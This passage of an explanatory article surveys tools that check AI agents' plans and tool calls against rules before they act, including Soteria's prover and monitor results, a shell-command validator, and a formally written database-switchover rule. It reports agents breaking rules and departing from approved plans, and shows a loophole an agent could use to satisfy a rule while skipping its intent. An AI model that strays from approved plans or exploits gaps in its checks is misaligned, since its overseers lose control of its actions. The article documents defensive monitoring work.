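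One example is a plan to cancel an airline booking. It looks up the booking and confirms that the customer made it within the last 24 hours, but never checks whether the customer has already flown. The prover rejects the plan because a rule requires that check before any cancellation. In doing so, it applies the guide word "missing" automatically. Another rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor that checks one call at a time can't enforce this rule, because the read-back hasn't happened yet when the agent writes the file. Soteria can confirm beforehand that every successful path includes the read-back.

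The tests covered 207 tasks in airline service, shop service and work with files. With Soteria, four models broke no rules, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative. He and colleagues also tested the system on the 50 airline tasks while adding its parts one at a time. "Success" in the table means the agent completed the task and broke no rule.

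| Parts in use | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plan that nothing checks | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| The prover checks the plan | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| The agent also builds its plan from ready-made parts | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| The monitor also checks each call | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Checking the plan alone prevented only three violations for each model. Most plans were already sound. In a related test with GPT-5.4-mini and the ready-made parts, 65 of 68 plans passed the prover. Most of the remaining violations therefore probably came from agents that departed from an approved plan.

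The monitor blocks whatever breaks the rules, and the researchers counted violations of those same rules, so the zero counts show that the monitor works but not that the rules were complete. He and colleagues corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. Writing the 24 to 41 rules for each set of tasks took a few hours, which is reasonable for a job that a company repeats. Running the system on an airline task with GPT-5.4-mini cost about 12 cents, compared with 3 cents for the agent alone.

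Other checks are faster and narrower. Althoubi's program for shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) looks for bad syntax, programs that don't exist and options that a program doesn't accept. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of valid ones, or 7% in a refined version, and typically took less than three milliseconds. But Althoubi made the invalid commands by altering valid ones. The program also doesn't try to judge what the agent meant to do, so it isn't designed to catch a valid command that deletes the wrong database.

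*Prefix Executability* (2026) has a checklist closer to a hazard review. Before the agent acts, the software confirms that each planned call has the arguments it needs, that their values come from the request, the initial state or an earlier step, and that no value is out of date. Such a check could catch the wrong address at step 7. *ToolGate* (2026) checks conditions before each call and the result afterwards. The check on the result is useful for most steps but comes too late for a deletion.

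In the mixing plant, the software tries the proposed actions in a simulation and rejects any that break the plant's limits. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded on its first attempt in all 60 runs, ten of which had no fault. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 51. When its first attempt failed, feedback from the checks didn't always help, and it recovered in only a third of the cases where a sensor was faulty. Vyas and colleagues had a plant model that could predict the effect of each valve. Few companies have a similar model of their own software, though a spare copy of the database would be enough to rehearse steps 1 to 6.

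Guide words may be most useful for finding the rules that such software enforces. In Soteria's notation, a first attempt at a rule for step 5 could be:

∀*s* : Switch. ∃*c* : Compare. *c* ≺ *s* ∧ *c*.old = *s*.old ∧ *c*.new = *s*.new ∧ *c*.result = "no differences"

Every call *s* that switches the application over must follow a call *c* that compared the same two databases and found no differences. A reviewer who applies "out of sequence" to the comparison will notice that the agent could compare the data, copy one table again and then switch over without breaking this rule. The rule therefore has to forbid any copying between *c* and *s*. Customers could also change the data in that interval, and their writes don't appear in the record of the agent's calls. The rule would therefore also have to require the agent to make a call immediately before *s* to confirm that writes are still off.
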